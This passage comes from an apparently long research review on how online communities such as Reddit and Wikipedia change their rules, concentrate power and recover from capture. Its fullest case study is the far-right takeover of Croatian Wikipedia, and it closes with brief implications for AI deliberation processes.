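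Existing boards did rewrite their rules, however. Van Koevering and colleagues counted 2,691 cases in which the mix of categories in a subreddit's rules changed by at least half between one archived copy and the next. Some of these changes were probably gradual, because the archive contains fewer than five copies per subreddit on average, and years of small edits may separate two copies. The language model also matched the majority view of human coders on only 67% of rules, so a minor rewording could look like a different rule. With those limits, basic norms seem to have been the most stable. Relative to how common they were, rules against harassment and off-topic posts changed least, and rules about enforcement changed most.

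Some of this change was guided. Many subreddits adopted broader sets of rules around May 2018, when Reddit redesigned its site. After Reddit banned a number of communities in June 2020, subreddits became less likely to copy one another's rules on hate speech and harassment, perhaps because the company was now dealing with both itself.

*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) used more frequent copies of the rules of 5,225 subreddits, from April 2018 to December 2023. On average, a subreddit's rules stayed the same for 378 days. The paper also analysed members' comments about how their community was run. These became more favourable immediately after moderators added a rule, but the improvement usually faded after about six months. Members' approval reflects their values more closely than the text of a rule does, though people who comment publicly on the moderators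 may differ from those who don't.

Nearly anyone can edit Wikipedia's rules, yet the same early pages have remained central for well over a decade. On Reddit, only a subreddit's moderators can edit its rules, and they often make large changes. The measures used for the two sites are too different for an exact comparison, but they suggest that a right to edit the rules doesn't by itself give later members much power over them. A change on Wikipedia has to survive objections from everyone who prefers the old version, while a few moderators need only agree among themselves. Moderators can therefore correct a bad rule more easily, but they can impose one just as easily.

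*Governing online goods* (Frey, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether communities become more formal as they age. It covered about 80,000 communities: 67,462 subreddits, 9,855 servers for the building game Minecraft, and 45 unofficial servers for the role-playing game World of Warcraft. It counted written rules on Reddit and World of Warcraft, and on Minecraft it counted the add-on programs that administrators install to govern players' behaviour.

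On Reddit and Minecraft, where Frey and colleagues could measure size and participation, larger communities and those with more regular participants tended to have more rules. Age had no consistent effect. Older World of Warcraft servers had more rules than younger ones. Once the researchers allowed for size and participation, older subreddits had slightly fewer rules, and on Minecraft age made no significant difference by itself. The researchers combine age, size and participation into "maturity" and report that mature communities are more formal, but on Reddit and Minecraft this mainly reflects size and participation. Van Koevering and colleagues also found that a subreddit's size was the most consistent predictor of whether it would adopt a rule, and that the effects of age were small and mixed.

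Frey and colleagues largely compared different communities with one another instead of following each one as it aged. If young subreddits now start with long sets of rules, older ones will look informal even if they have been adding rules for years. The comparison also can't show whether growth leads communities to write more rules or more rules help them grow. The Minecraft programs come closer to enforcement than anything else the researchers counted, because software applies them automatically. The written rules are only text, and 84% of the statements the researchers classified described what people should do without mentioning a penalty.

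### When the text stays the same

Enforcement of a rule can change a lot even when its wording stays the same. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide for researchers who study the site's neutral point of view policy, notes that Wikipedia's policies have become stable in recent years but compliance with them has kept changing. On English Wikipedia, the number of sentences without a citation has fallen steadily over ten years. Once editors have judged a source to be unreliable, it typically stays in an article for only a third as long as before. Both findings suggest that editors act on the old sourcing rules, though some of the new citations may come from people who add them without any pressure.

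Moderators sometimes change how they enforce rules before they change the text. A Reddit moderator told Kiene and colleagues that their moderation team occasionally finds that the written rules no longer match how it applies them, and rewrites the rules to fit. The administrators of one fan wiki overhauled their rules partly to record unwritten norms. In such cases, the norm changed before the new rule was written, perhaps years before, so a researcher who looks for the cause in the weeks before the rule appeared will miss it.

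New interpretations are the hardest to detect. Wikipedia's central rules rely on broad ideas such as neutrality and civility, and people can disagree about how to apply them without disputing the wording. Heaberlin and DeDeo suggest that editors who dislike a central rule may find it more effective to reinterpret it than to replace it, because new pages receive so little attention. Some of the arguments take place in essays. One essay describes editors who push a biased view while remaining scrupulously polite, using the civility rule as cover for breaking the neutrality rule.

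Editors gradually changed what English Wikipedia's neutrality rule meant in practice, yet the page about it dates from 2001 and was still the most central of all in 2015. A researcher would have to read how editors used the rule in particular disputes, year after year, to detect this change, because counting links, banners or rules would not reveal it. Stable rules are therefore poor evidence that a community's values have stayed the same. Later members also have more freedom than the entrenched text suggests. They can reinterpret a rule to correct a founder's mistake without winning a vote to change it, but they can also abandon a founding principle this way without anyone openly deciding to.

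## Who ends up in control of a self-governing community?

Somebody has to decide which edits stay, whom to block and how an old rule applies to a new case. Nearly anyone can take part in these decisions in a young community, but in a large, old one a few people often make most of them, and newer members may find it hard to get a say.

### The iron law of oligarchy

The German sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1915) that as democratic organisations grow, they turn into oligarchies, in which a few people rule. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". He reasoned that growth makes an organisation more complex, so it comes to depend on a small group of leaders, who gain control over the means of exercising authority. The leaders then develop interests of their own, above all in preserving the organisation, and steer it away from what the members want.

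Suppose ten people start a wiki about a video game. They can all discuss each deletion. Once a thousand people contribute, that is no longer practical, so three of the founders take over deletions. They learn the procedures, get to know each other and decide who else may delete pages. Some years later, even if none of them is greedy or dishonest, they may care more about a tidy site than about the guides that players want to write.

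Many scholars expected wikis to be an exception. A wiki can have any number of administrators, and most wikis let anyone edit the pages where members discuss the rules.

### A test on 683 wikis

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the iron law on wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom). They took the 1% of Wikia's wikis with the most contributors and dropped those with faulty data, which left 683. The median wiki had 218 editors and seven administrators. Using a record of every edit from 2004 to April 2010, they compared weeks when a wiki had more contributors with weeks when it had fewer, allowing for its age, its number of pages and how busy it was.

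| Prediction for a growing wiki | What the researchers counted each week | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New administrators become rarer | Whether the wiki appointed one | Clearly rarer |
| Administrators do more of the governing | Their edits to pages about rules and running the site | Slightly more |
| Administrators reject more of the members' work | Their reversals of edits by experienced members | Slightly more |

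Members counted as experienced if they had at least five unreversed edits and no more than a quarter of their edits had been reversed. This definition was meant to exclude vandals, so that a reversal would show a real disagreement about what the wiki should contain.

Growth in a wiki's number of contributors has a fairly large effect on whether it appoints administrators. If the number doubled while everything else stayed the same, the odds that the wiki appointed an administrator in a given week fell by about 14%.

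The other two effects are much smaller than the paper's wording suggests. In both the manuscript accepted by the *Journal of Communication* and a short conference version, Shaw and Hill write that 1% more contributors goes with 3% more governing edits by administrators and 5% more reversals. But the coefficients in the manuscript's table are 0.025 and 0.045. Interpreted by Shaw and Hill's own method, these mean increases of about 0.025% and 0.045%, roughly a hundred times smaller. A supplementary analysis that uses shares also suggests smaller effects. With ten times as many contributors, administrators' share of edits to governing pages would rise by about 5 percentage points, and the share of experienced members' edits that administrators reverse would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

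Shaw and Hill acknowledge that the changes in a typical wiki amount to fractions of an edit per week, which members might not notice, although even one reversal can discourage a volunteer. They also write that wikis that already had many administrators were less likely to appoint another, but the coefficient in their table is positive. If the table is right, wikis that had shared administrative powers widely tended to keep sharing them.

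Shaw and Hill conclude that a small group "present at the beginning" monopolises administrator positions, but none of their three tests measures how long the first administrators stayed. Their measure of community size also includes everyone who ever contributed, even people who left years earlier. Their example, a wiki about Seattle, fits the theory only partly. As the theory predicts, it appointed no administrators between late 2005 and 2010, even though the number of contributors kept growing. But its administrators reversed experienced members' edits less often over time.

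The study provides good evidence that positions of authority are harder to gain in large wikis. Its evidence that leaders' aims there diverge from members' is weak, because a reversal may concern a date or the size of a picture rather than anything people value.

### Why did well-meaning newcomers stop staying?

Leaders can also keep their position without refusing anyone office if few newcomers stay long enough to want a leadership role. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined for years. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) attributes the decline partly to how the community treated new editors.

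The researchers had to separate vandals from newcomers who were trying to help, because a wiki loses nothing when vandals leave. They and volunteers from Wikipedia judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share who meant well fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed fairly level. Worse newcomers are therefore unlikely to have caused a decline that began in 2007.

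The reception for well-meaning newcomers got worse. In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of them had at least one edit from their first session reversed by other editors. A year later, the figure was 18.2%. Over the same period, the share who were still editing at least two months after they started fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover.

Software made rejection faster and less personal. Volunteers had written bots that reverse obvious vandalism within seconds, and programs such as Huggle that let a person approve or reject a stranger's edit with one click. By 2010, these tools accounted for 40% of the reversals that well-meaning newcomers experienced, up from none in 2006. Wikipedia's custom is for people whose edits are reversed to raise the matter on the article's discussion page. When newcomers did so in 2010, editors who had reversed them by hand replied 56% of the time, compared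 with 7% for Huggle's users.

However, reversals of first edits can't explain the whole fall in retention. The share of well-meaning newcomers who had a first edit reversed rose by 12 percentage points. If all these additional people had left, when they would otherwise have stayed at the 2006 rate, retention would have dropped by about 3 points, but it dropped by 14. Later reversals or the deletion of newcomers' articles may explain some of the rest. In Halfaker and colleagues' statistical model, newcomers became less likely to stay each year even after allowing for reversals, deletions and software, so something else was probably driving them away too.

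TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated most of this analysis on more than 700 large Wikia wikis in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (2018). The average wiki gained active editors for three or four years, then lost them. Newcomers who had an edit reversed in their first session were less likely to stay, by nearly the same amount as on Wikipedia. The wikis began in different years but declined at similar ages, which makes an outside cause such as the rise of Facebook unlikely.

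The timing fits the theory less well. Reversals of newcomers' edits, which were much rarer than on Wikipedia, increased during a wiki's first year and then stayed level while the wiki grew. They increased again in the fourth year, about when the number of active editors began to fall, so the decline may have partly caused this second increase. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from their data. They add in *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), a Community Data Science Collective blog post about the paper, that no existing research, including their own, explains the pattern satisfactorily. The replication and the test of the iron law are also not independent, because both used the largest 1% of Wikia's wikis in roughly the same years.

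### Were the gatekeepers wrong?

Established editors had good reason to become stricter. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *Wikipedia and the End of Open Collaboration?*, estimate that damaging edits rose from 5% of all edits in 2001–2004 to about 30% in 2007, or between 20,000 and 40,000 a day. Fame had made Wikipedia a more attractive target than it was as an obscure hobby project. One hoaxer linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the assassination of Robert Kennedy. The clothing brand North Face replaced photographs of parks with pictures showing its products.

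The same barriers can keep out useful people without the community noticing. *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* (Joseph, 2025), a profile of Hill, describes a fan site whose manager was proud of its new measures against unwanted content. Hill's team found that the measures had prevented more than 70% of bad contributions but had also reduced good ones by 20% to 40%, which nobody on the site had known. Hill used to be sceptical of any limits on contributing but now regards some as "legitimate and rational".

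*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) cites earlier research in which subtly higher barriers eventually reduced contributions from established members as well as newcomers. This is some evidence against the idea that established members raise barriers to protect their own position, though people often misjudge what is good for them.

Attempts to make newcomers more welcome have had limited success. Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled experiment on 27 non-English Wikipedias, testing a homepage that explained to newcomers how the site worked and suggested things to do. The homepage produced modest gains. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History*, report that another scheme, modelled on how traditional organisations introduce new members, had little effect on how many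 newcomers stayed. Perhaps a friendly introduction can't make up for rejection, or perhaps most people who try editing an encyclopedia don't enjoy it.

### Other explanations for concentrated control

Long-standing members may have more influence because they are better at the work. On English Wikipedia, the odds of having a change to a rule page reversed were about a third higher for an editor who had joined a week earlier than for one with a year's experience. A year's experience probably improves people's edits to the rules. When Halfaker and colleagues judged newcomers' edits, they had the impression that most reversals of well-meaning edits came from misunderstandings of the community's norms. But expertise in norms differs from expertise in chemistry, because the experts may have written the norms themselves.

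Older members may also keep control partly because most other members don't want to govern. Shaw and Hill found that ordinary members' edits to governing pages did not increase as wikis grew, although on most wikis they could edit these pages. But a lack of interest can't fully explain why older members kept control of the rules on Wikipedia, where some newer editors clearly wanted a say. As it became harder to get new policies accepted, the number of new essays, which are not binding, rose from 69 in 2005 to 164 in 2006 and was at least 185 in every later year. Newer editors' contributions were much more likely to survive in essays than on official rule pages.

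Burnout is harder to assess because Shaw and Hill counted appointments, but not refusals or resignations. Appointments could become rarer because administrators turn candidates away, or because the people they ask can see how tiring the job is and decline. A researcher would need records of who was nominated, who declined and why administrators left.

Some founders do give up power. Guido van Rossum had the final say over the programming language Python for more than 25 years, and programmers jokingly called him its "benevolent dictator for life". He stepped down in 2018, saying he was tired, after a bitter argument over a small addition to the language. Python's core developers then elected a council of five. Jimmy Wales gave up many of his special powers on Wikipedia and its sister sites in 2010, after volunteers objected to his deleting sexual images without discussion. These cases show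 that the iron law has exceptions, but they are hand-picked, and power did not pass to everyone. Only Python's core developers, a small fraction of the people who contribute to it or use it, elect the council.

A community with a formal hierarchy can still place some restraint on its leaders. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (Chakraborti, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) analysed 328 policy statements from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports over 350 open-source software projects. More of the rules applied to ordinary participants than to people in authority, but the rules for both groups were about equally strict, using words such as "must" and "may" in similar proportions. Chakraborti and colleagues take this as a sign of egalitarian ideals. The evidence is thin, because the comparison covers only 63 statements and could easily miss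 a difference. Many of the documents are also guides for projects that have just joined, so one would expect them to instruct newcomers more than leaders. And two equally strict rules can differ greatly in practice if leaders enforce only one of them.

Abolishing formal offices would not necessarily spread power more widely. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point to Jo Freeman's essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), about activist groups that avoided formal rules and leaders. Informal hierarchies appeared anyway, and newcomers can find these harder to understand than written ones, where administrators are at least listed.

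These explanations could all be true at once, and the records don't show how much each contributes. Only entrenchment implies that leaders are keeping power against the members' wishes. Testing it directly would require asking administrators and ordinary members what they want from the community and comparing the answers, which none of these studies did.

### Whose conclusions would a deliberation report?

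People who drop out of a long deliberation have no say in its conclusions, and many of those who stay may have little say either. Suppose 150 people remain after ten years, and 15 of them are moderators. The moderators decide which arguments are off topic, choose which proposals go to a vote, and write up the results. They will probably present the conclusions as those of the whole group, and a reader would have no way to tell whether the other 135 agree.

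This would matter little if the moderators had much the same values as everyone else. The wiki studies don't establish whether they do, because they measure appointments and edits rather than values. They show that people who stay and hold office have more say over what counts as an acceptable contribution, and that a community can lose many good contributions without realising it. In a deliberation, some of those lost contributions could be moral arguments that would have changed the outcome.

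A deliberation with real influence over AI would also attract far more manipulation than an encyclopedia does. If moderators responded as Wikipedia's editors did, they would have defensible reasons for restricting who could take part and how, but they would exclude honest dissenters along with the manipulators. Without restrictions, manipulators could take control of the deliberation.

Members' freedom to leave could also affect who ends up in control. Shaw and Hill cite earlier work predicting that voluntary associations will be governed less democratically when members can easily leave, presumably because unhappy members quit instead of fighting for change. Nobody could escape the results of a long reflection that included all of humanity, so people might fight for control of it more fiercely than anyone fights for control of a fan wiki.

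Leike's proposal builds on mini-publics, which avoid part of the problem because their members leave before anyone can become a veteran. But the organisers remain from one mini-public to the next and choose the questions, the briefings and the voting rule, so the iron law of oligarchy would apply more to them than to the participants.

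## How is a community captured, and what brings it back?

In many large communities a few people make most of the decisions, but they usually still serve roughly the community's original purpose. A community is captured when a small faction takes over its official positions and rules and uses them for its own ends. The best-documented online case is Croatian Wikipedia. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of its administrators filled articles with far-right bias and falsehoods, and blocked editors who objected. The edition has since largely recovered, so it offers evidence about both capture and recovery.

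### What the administrators did with the encyclopedia

The worst distortions concerned the Second World War. From 1941 to 1945 the Ustasha, a Croatian fascist movement, ruled a Nazi puppet state and murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. Its Jasenovac concentration camp was among the largest in Europe. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, report that between 2017 and 2020 Croatian Wikipedia called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp". The article gave low death tolls from known deniers the same weight as historians' figures. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all called it a concentration and extermination camp.

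Other examples appear in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* (2021). One Croatian Wikipedia article claimed that Hitler attacked Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans. Another claimed that the European Union had used propaganda to trick Croatians into joining.

Most of Croatian Wikipedia had nothing to do with the political subjects the faction cared about. In 2011, Kubelka and Šoštarić asked 24 experts to compare 250 randomly chosen pairs of articles from Croatian Wikipedia and the country's national encyclopedia. The experts judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral, compared with 98% of the national encyclopedia's. That was early in the takeover, and a later sample might have looked worse. But a measure of average quality could easily miss a faction that cares about a limited set of political subjects, because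 such a faction can leave the articles on chemistry alone.

The group seems to have disagreed with other Wikipedians about the encyclopedia's purpose. According to Cyber Security News, which summarised an investigation commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation (the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia), the group thought the edition existed for the Croatian nation-state and should reflect conservative, patriotic views. The edition's membership changed because people with these values forced out people with different ones. None of the published accounts describes much persuasion, so individual members did not necessarily come to hold new values.

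### How each step made the next one easier

Croatian Wikipedia opened in February 2003. Its founding editors became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. Kharazian and colleagues used interviews to reconstruct what happened next. They call the two leading figures Admin 1 and Admin 2, withholding their usernames.

The most useful office was bureaucrat, Wikipedia's term for someone who can appoint and remove administrators. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled that for a time Admin 1 was "practically the only active bureaucrat" on the Croatian edition. Contributors could gain office only through personal ties with the group around him.

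According to a steward, a volunteer elected to hold powers across all editions, Admin 2 then brought in friendly administrators and two friendly checkusers. Checkusers can see the technical data behind an account, such as its internet address, which helps them tell when one person is running several accounts. The steward said that one of these checkusers later fabricated such data to clear Admin 2 during an investigation.

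Control of this office made cheating much safer. An administrator known as Kubura ran about eighty sockpuppets, or false accounts posing as separate people, and The Record reports that he used sockpuppets to manipulate discussions and elections. In 2014 only about 150 people made more than five edits in a typical month, so the votes of even half of the eighty accounts could have swung almost any decision.

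The edition had no written policy on when an administrator could block someone, and the group blocked its critics freely. One editor who pointed out the far-right bias was blocked under a rule against hate speech. Another, who wrote about LGBT subjects, told the researchers that administrators watched for these edits and repeatedly deleted them over technicalities of language or style. As people left in disgust or were blocked, fewer remained to vote against the group's next candidate or to witness what the group did.

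The group never needed to persuade a majority. It settled its positions in private, later using the chat services Discord and Telegram, and announced them as if everyone agreed. So the edition's public discussion pages, which researchers would normally treat as the record of how members reached a decision, show more agreement than existed.

### Why couldn't the members remove them?

As late as June 2021, the edition's page about administrators described their role and listed their names but gave no procedure for removing one. An editor told Kharazian and colleagues that administrators behaved like medieval lords and feared only that another administrator might argue with them. The group had its own people among the bureaucrats, who alone could take away an administrator's powers locally, and among the checkusers, who alone could prove that a vote was rigged.

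Some unhappy editors moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which serves speakers of all the closely related languages of the former Yugoslavia. One interviewee called it a project for "refugees". Leaving solved the problem for these editors but made it worse for the edition they left.

Publicity did not work either. Smallbones (2021) recounts in *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper the *Signpost*, that editors had been complaining since about 2007. In September 2013 a Facebook page began exposing the worst articles, a national daily put the story on its front page, and Croatia's education minister told pupils and students to use other sources. The group stayed in control for another seven years. The minister's advice may even have suited them, since it discouraged people who might have outvoted them. Robert Kurelić, a historian at the University of Pula,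 suggested instead that more people should join and write, but they would have met the same administrators.

### Help from outside

Each language edition makes its own rules and chooses its own leaders. Only the stewards, the Foundation, and some volunteers who patrol many wikis for vandalism work above the level of the editions, and the Foundation's staff rarely intervene in local affairs.

The Croatian dissidents appealed to this upper layer through requests for comment, which are open written discussions on a site that all the editions share. Kharazian and colleagues list three such requests about Croatian Wikipedia. For years these discussions changed nothing. In November 2020, after evidence of Kubura's sockpuppets came out, a request for comment ended with him banned from every Wikimedia project. Other members of the group lost their powers around this time, some as late as March 2021.

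Volunteers seem to have imposed the ban. The Record credits the Foundation, but Smallbones attributes the ban to the request for comment, in which volunteers decide. Kharazian and colleagues also give volunteers most of the credit for removing the other administrators. The Foundation began planning its investigation that month, its investigator started work in February 2021, and the report appeared in June, after the leaders had gone.

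The sockpuppets probably mattered so much because they were easy for strangers to judge. Someone in Prague or Chicago can't easily tell whether an article in Croatian treats a disputed episode fairly, but they can see the problem when dozens of apparent voters are one man. If this is right, a more disciplined group that used only real accounts might still be in charge.

The outsiders supplied several things that the edition had lost. Their powers didn't depend on the group's consent, and they could examine accounts without relying on the group's checkusers. People whom the group had blocked at home could still speak on the shared site. The outsiders could also judge the administrators by principles that Wikipedia's editions had accepted before the group took over. The edition's own consensus, such as it was, supported the administrators, so only a comparison with those earlier principles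 could show that the edition had been captured. A wiki with no parent organisation and no shared founding principles would have had none of this help. After a decade of failed attempts from within, this edition seems unlikely to have recovered soon without it.

*The Case of the Croatian Wikipedia*, a report for the Foundation by an anonymous outside expert who is a native speaker, concludes that the group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". It attributes much of the problem to the early decision to create separate national editions for what is nearly one language. This let editors sort themselves by political outlook, so each edition lost the variety of opinion that normally keeps articles balanced. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood this risk.

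The expert recommended that Croatian editors rebuild their local government with help from the wider movement, choose administrators jointly with the sister editions, and explore a full merger. He also called the failure of the requests for comment a significant weakness in Wikipedia's global governance, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names to retake the edition.

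### How has the edition fared since?

Interviews from 2022 suggest an improvement. One long-standing contributor told Kharazian and colleagues that the new administrators had welcomed an article on Croatia's minority languages, which would have been "impossible" under the old ones. By July 2022, the page about administrators included basic rules for their conduct. But the blocking policy was still a draft that October, nearly two years after the global ban. A new administrator said that fighting vandalism took up much of the time they wanted to spend writing rules.

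From 2020 to early 2022 the edition had more than 200 editors who made at least five edits a month, but by July 2024 it had about 135, slightly fewer than in 2014, when the old group was in charge. Older wikis tend to lose editors anyway, so the decline is weak evidence that something is still wrong, but it does leave fewer people to notice a second attempt at capture. The four editions still have not merged.

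Kharazian and colleagues describe the situation as "now largely fixed" in *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, a Community Data Science Collective blog post about their study. This seems fair for how the edition is governed, but counts of editors and rules can't show how many of the distorted articles have been corrected.

Recovery took about ten years, or thirteen counting from the first complaints. That supports Christiano's expectation that decline is rarely permanent, though this group recovered with outside help.

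### Why did the sister editions escape?

Having separate national editions cannot be the whole explanation, because Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedia were separate too. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared the Croatian edition with the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian ones. Between April and October 2022, they interviewed five Croatian contributors, four Serbian contributors, five people who worked across many editions, and one editor from English Wikipedia. They coded the transcripts, grouped the codes into themes, and used the themes to build a three-part explanation.

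The first is how attractive an edition is to a faction that wants to spread a message. The Croatian and Serbian editions each had a large readership and a national narrative that a faction could promote. The Bosnian edition had a small audience, and few people outside Wikipedia knew that the Serbo-Croatian one existed.

| Edition | Active editors per month | Devices used to read it per month | Value to a nationalist faction | Routes to office in the early years |
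|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million | High | Personal ties |
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million | High | Open to active newcomers |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million | Lower | Not examined in detail |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million | Lower | Not examined in detail |

(The editor and reader figures are monthly averages since 2016.)

Another factor is how open the bureaucracy is to new members. One of Serbian Wikipedia's founders recalled offering administrator powers to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat powers to anyone who stayed for two. This produced a large and mixed group of officials. Another Serbian contributor put the balance between liberals and right-wingers at about "50-50", so neither camp could easily take over.

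The remaining factor is whether written rules bind the administrators. Serbian Wikipedia has a procedure for removing administrators who abuse their powers or lose the community's confidence. Only accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits may vote, which makes it harder to win an election with sockpuppets. Serbia also has a Wikimedia chapter, which is a legally registered charity. Chapters don't usually control articles, but interviewees thought the Serbian one attracted outside attention, so people would have been more likely to notice a takeover.

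The generous Serbian policy looks risky, since ten determined nationalists could all have become bureaucrats within two months. Kharazian and colleagues accept that openness exposes a community to more bad contributions. In their model, an attractive target's risk of capture is lowest when it has both an open bureaucracy and formal rules, moderate when it has only one of them, and highest when it has neither.

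### How much can four editions prove?

The comparison effectively rests on Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia, because the other editions were less tempting targets. These two differed in both openness and rules, so the evidence can't show which mattered more, or whether either would have been enough alone. Serbian also has more native speakers, about 7.3 million compared with about 4.9 million for Croatian, and the Croatian edition lost its founders' leadership early. Any of these differences might have decided the outcome.

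The lack of rules may also have been partly a result of the capture, since a group that governs by favour has a reason not to write down how to remove an administrator. The Croatian page that Kharazian and colleagues examined dates from 2021, after the group had been in power for a decade, so it is poor evidence of which rules were missing when the takeover began. The interviews help because some participants had been editing since 2004 or 2005, but they were recalling events from more than fifteen years earlier and already knew the outcome.

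Two former administrators accused of leading the capture did not respond to the researchers' interview request. None of the three researchers speaks the editions' languages fluently, so they interviewed people in English and used machine translation to read the editions' governance discussions. Contributors who speak only Croatian or Serbian, and supporters of the old regime, are largely missing from the interviews.

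Serbian Wikipedia may not have escaped capture either. A reader commenting on *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, Bri and Bayer's review of the study for the *Signpost*, wrote that the Serbian edition "absolutely did not escape a similar fate". According to The Record, the Foundation's report also pointed to possible far-right editing there. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge nationalist bias in all four editions, but they argue that a group took complete control of decisions, disputes and discipline only in the Croatian one. This distinction is sensible, but it also means that a community can avoid capture and still publish some of the same falsehoods.

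Nobody knows how common capture is. The researchers call Croatian Wikipedia an apparent outlier in their blog post, but their paper mentions reports of similar problems on the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. In a request for comment on the Azerbaijani edition, editors complained of abusive blocks, sockpuppets, decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and revisionist articles about the Armenian Genocide. The request closed in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, and a steward acknowledged that the edition's problems needed deeper work. These are only the cases in which somebody complained on a shared site, usually in English, so they would not include an edition whose dissidents gave up quietly.

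### Capture or disagreement?

English Wikipedia's coverage of the Holocaust in Poland is much harder to classify than Croatian Wikipedia, which is an easy case, at least in retrospect. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein (2023) argued that a group of committed editors had spent a decade promoting a version of history favoured by Polish nationalists. In their account, the articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews, and blamed Jews for their own persecution. Grabowski and Klein examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion and other behind-the-scenes pages, and interviewed editors.

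Editors whom they criticised rejected the charge. One of them, the sociologist Piotr Konieczny, replied that the essay misrepresented the evidence and repeated a story spread by a banned editor. English Wikipedia had banned one of the fiercest opponents of the accused editors for harassment, and he had kept returning through sockpuppet accounts. His conduct made it harder for bystanders to decide whom to believe, though it doesn't refute the historians' complaints about the articles.

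The Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that serves as English Wikipedia's highest court, opened a case on its own initiative soon after the essay appeared. In May 2023, it banned several editors from the subject, including some from both sides. The committee's job is to judge how editors behave, not what articles should contain, so it did not decide which version of the history was right. Klein objected that such a ruling could suggest that distorting history was acceptable if done politely.

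She has identified a real gap. A panel that judges only behaviour can punish insults and fake accounts, which is how the Croatian group fell, but it will struggle with a courteous editor who consistently chooses poor sources. But if the panel also ruled on history, it would need expertise it doesn't have, and a faction would gain far more by taking it over.

The accused editors had not taken over English Wikipedia's positions of authority. Their opponents could edit the same pages, complain to officials whom the accused had not appointed, and publicise the dispute without losing their accounts. So even if Grabowski and Klein are right about every article, English Wikipedia was not captured in the way Croatian Wikipedia was. It would be closer to a case of a few people with strong convictions and plenty of time outlasting everyone else. The records can show whether critics kept their accounts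 and whether the voters were real people, but judging whether the winners were right also takes somebody who knows the history.

Complaints from people who lost an argument are especially hard to interpret. In the Balkan Studies Center's *Is Wikipedia being used for radical political agenda in the Balkans?*, a group of historians and political scientists describe how professors and students set out in March 2021 to expand Bosnian Wikipedia. Long-standing administrators removed many of their articles and edits, which the group considered harmless. The group's account gives only one side, so it is hard to tell whether a clique was suppressing scholarship or the newcomers had just broken conventions they hadn't learned.

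### When the pressure comes from governments

No published account suggests that a government ran the Croatian group. Government influence is harder to resist because governments can offer editors rewards and threaten them with prison. In September 2021 the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users from all its sites, and twelve others lost their administrative powers. Four of the twelve were among Chinese Wikipedia's ten most active administrators. Kharazian and colleagues cite reporting that the banned administrators had pushed a pro-Beijing line, interfered in elections and harassed other volunteers, including one case of physical assault.

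This case also weakens the argument that a merger would have protected Croatian Wikipedia. Bri and Bayer point out that Chinese Wikipedia chose early on to remain a single edition for contributors from the mainland, Hong Kong, Taiwan and elsewhere. Software converts between their writing systems, and a policy discourages statements that treat China as the centre of the world. Bri and Bayer wonder whether a similar arrangement could have protected the Croatian edition from nationalism. It might have helped, but it was not enough on the Chinese edition.

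In December 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation banned sixteen users in the Middle East and North Africa for editing with a conflict of interest, including seven administrators of Arabic Wikipedia. Democracy for the Arab World Now, a human rights organisation, accused the Saudi government of controlling them. Two Arabic Wikipedians had already received prison sentences of 32 and 8 years in Saudi Arabia, and the authorities in Belarus have also arrested editors. An outside body can remove a compromised administrator's powers, but it can't protect honest volunteers from their own police, and those who stay may keep quiet about the subjects that matter most to them.

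More recently, American politicians have put pressure on the Foundation itself. In April 2025, Ed Martin, then the interim United States attorney for Washington, wrote to question its tax-exempt status and accused it of letting foreign actors manipulate information. That August, the Republican leaders of a congressional inquiry into organised bias on Wikipedia asked for data that could identify editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined. Coordinated editing is a real problem, and the Arbitration Committee had banned eight editors from Israeli-Palestinian subjects in January 2025. But a list of names would also help a government intimidate editors it disliked.

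The Croatian dissidents eventually succeeded because they could appeal to people the captors did not control. If a government gained control of the Foundation, it could influence every edition at once, and editors would have no higher body within Wikipedia to appeal to.

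## When do communities correct themselves or reason well?

Croatian Wikipedia recovered only after outsiders intervened, but English Wikipedia seems to have corrected a serious fault by itself. Many of its early articles treated pseudoscience and conspiracy theories as respectable positions in an open debate. By 2020, editors had generally rewritten them to present the claims as false or unsupported.

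### How English Wikipedia turned against fringe claims

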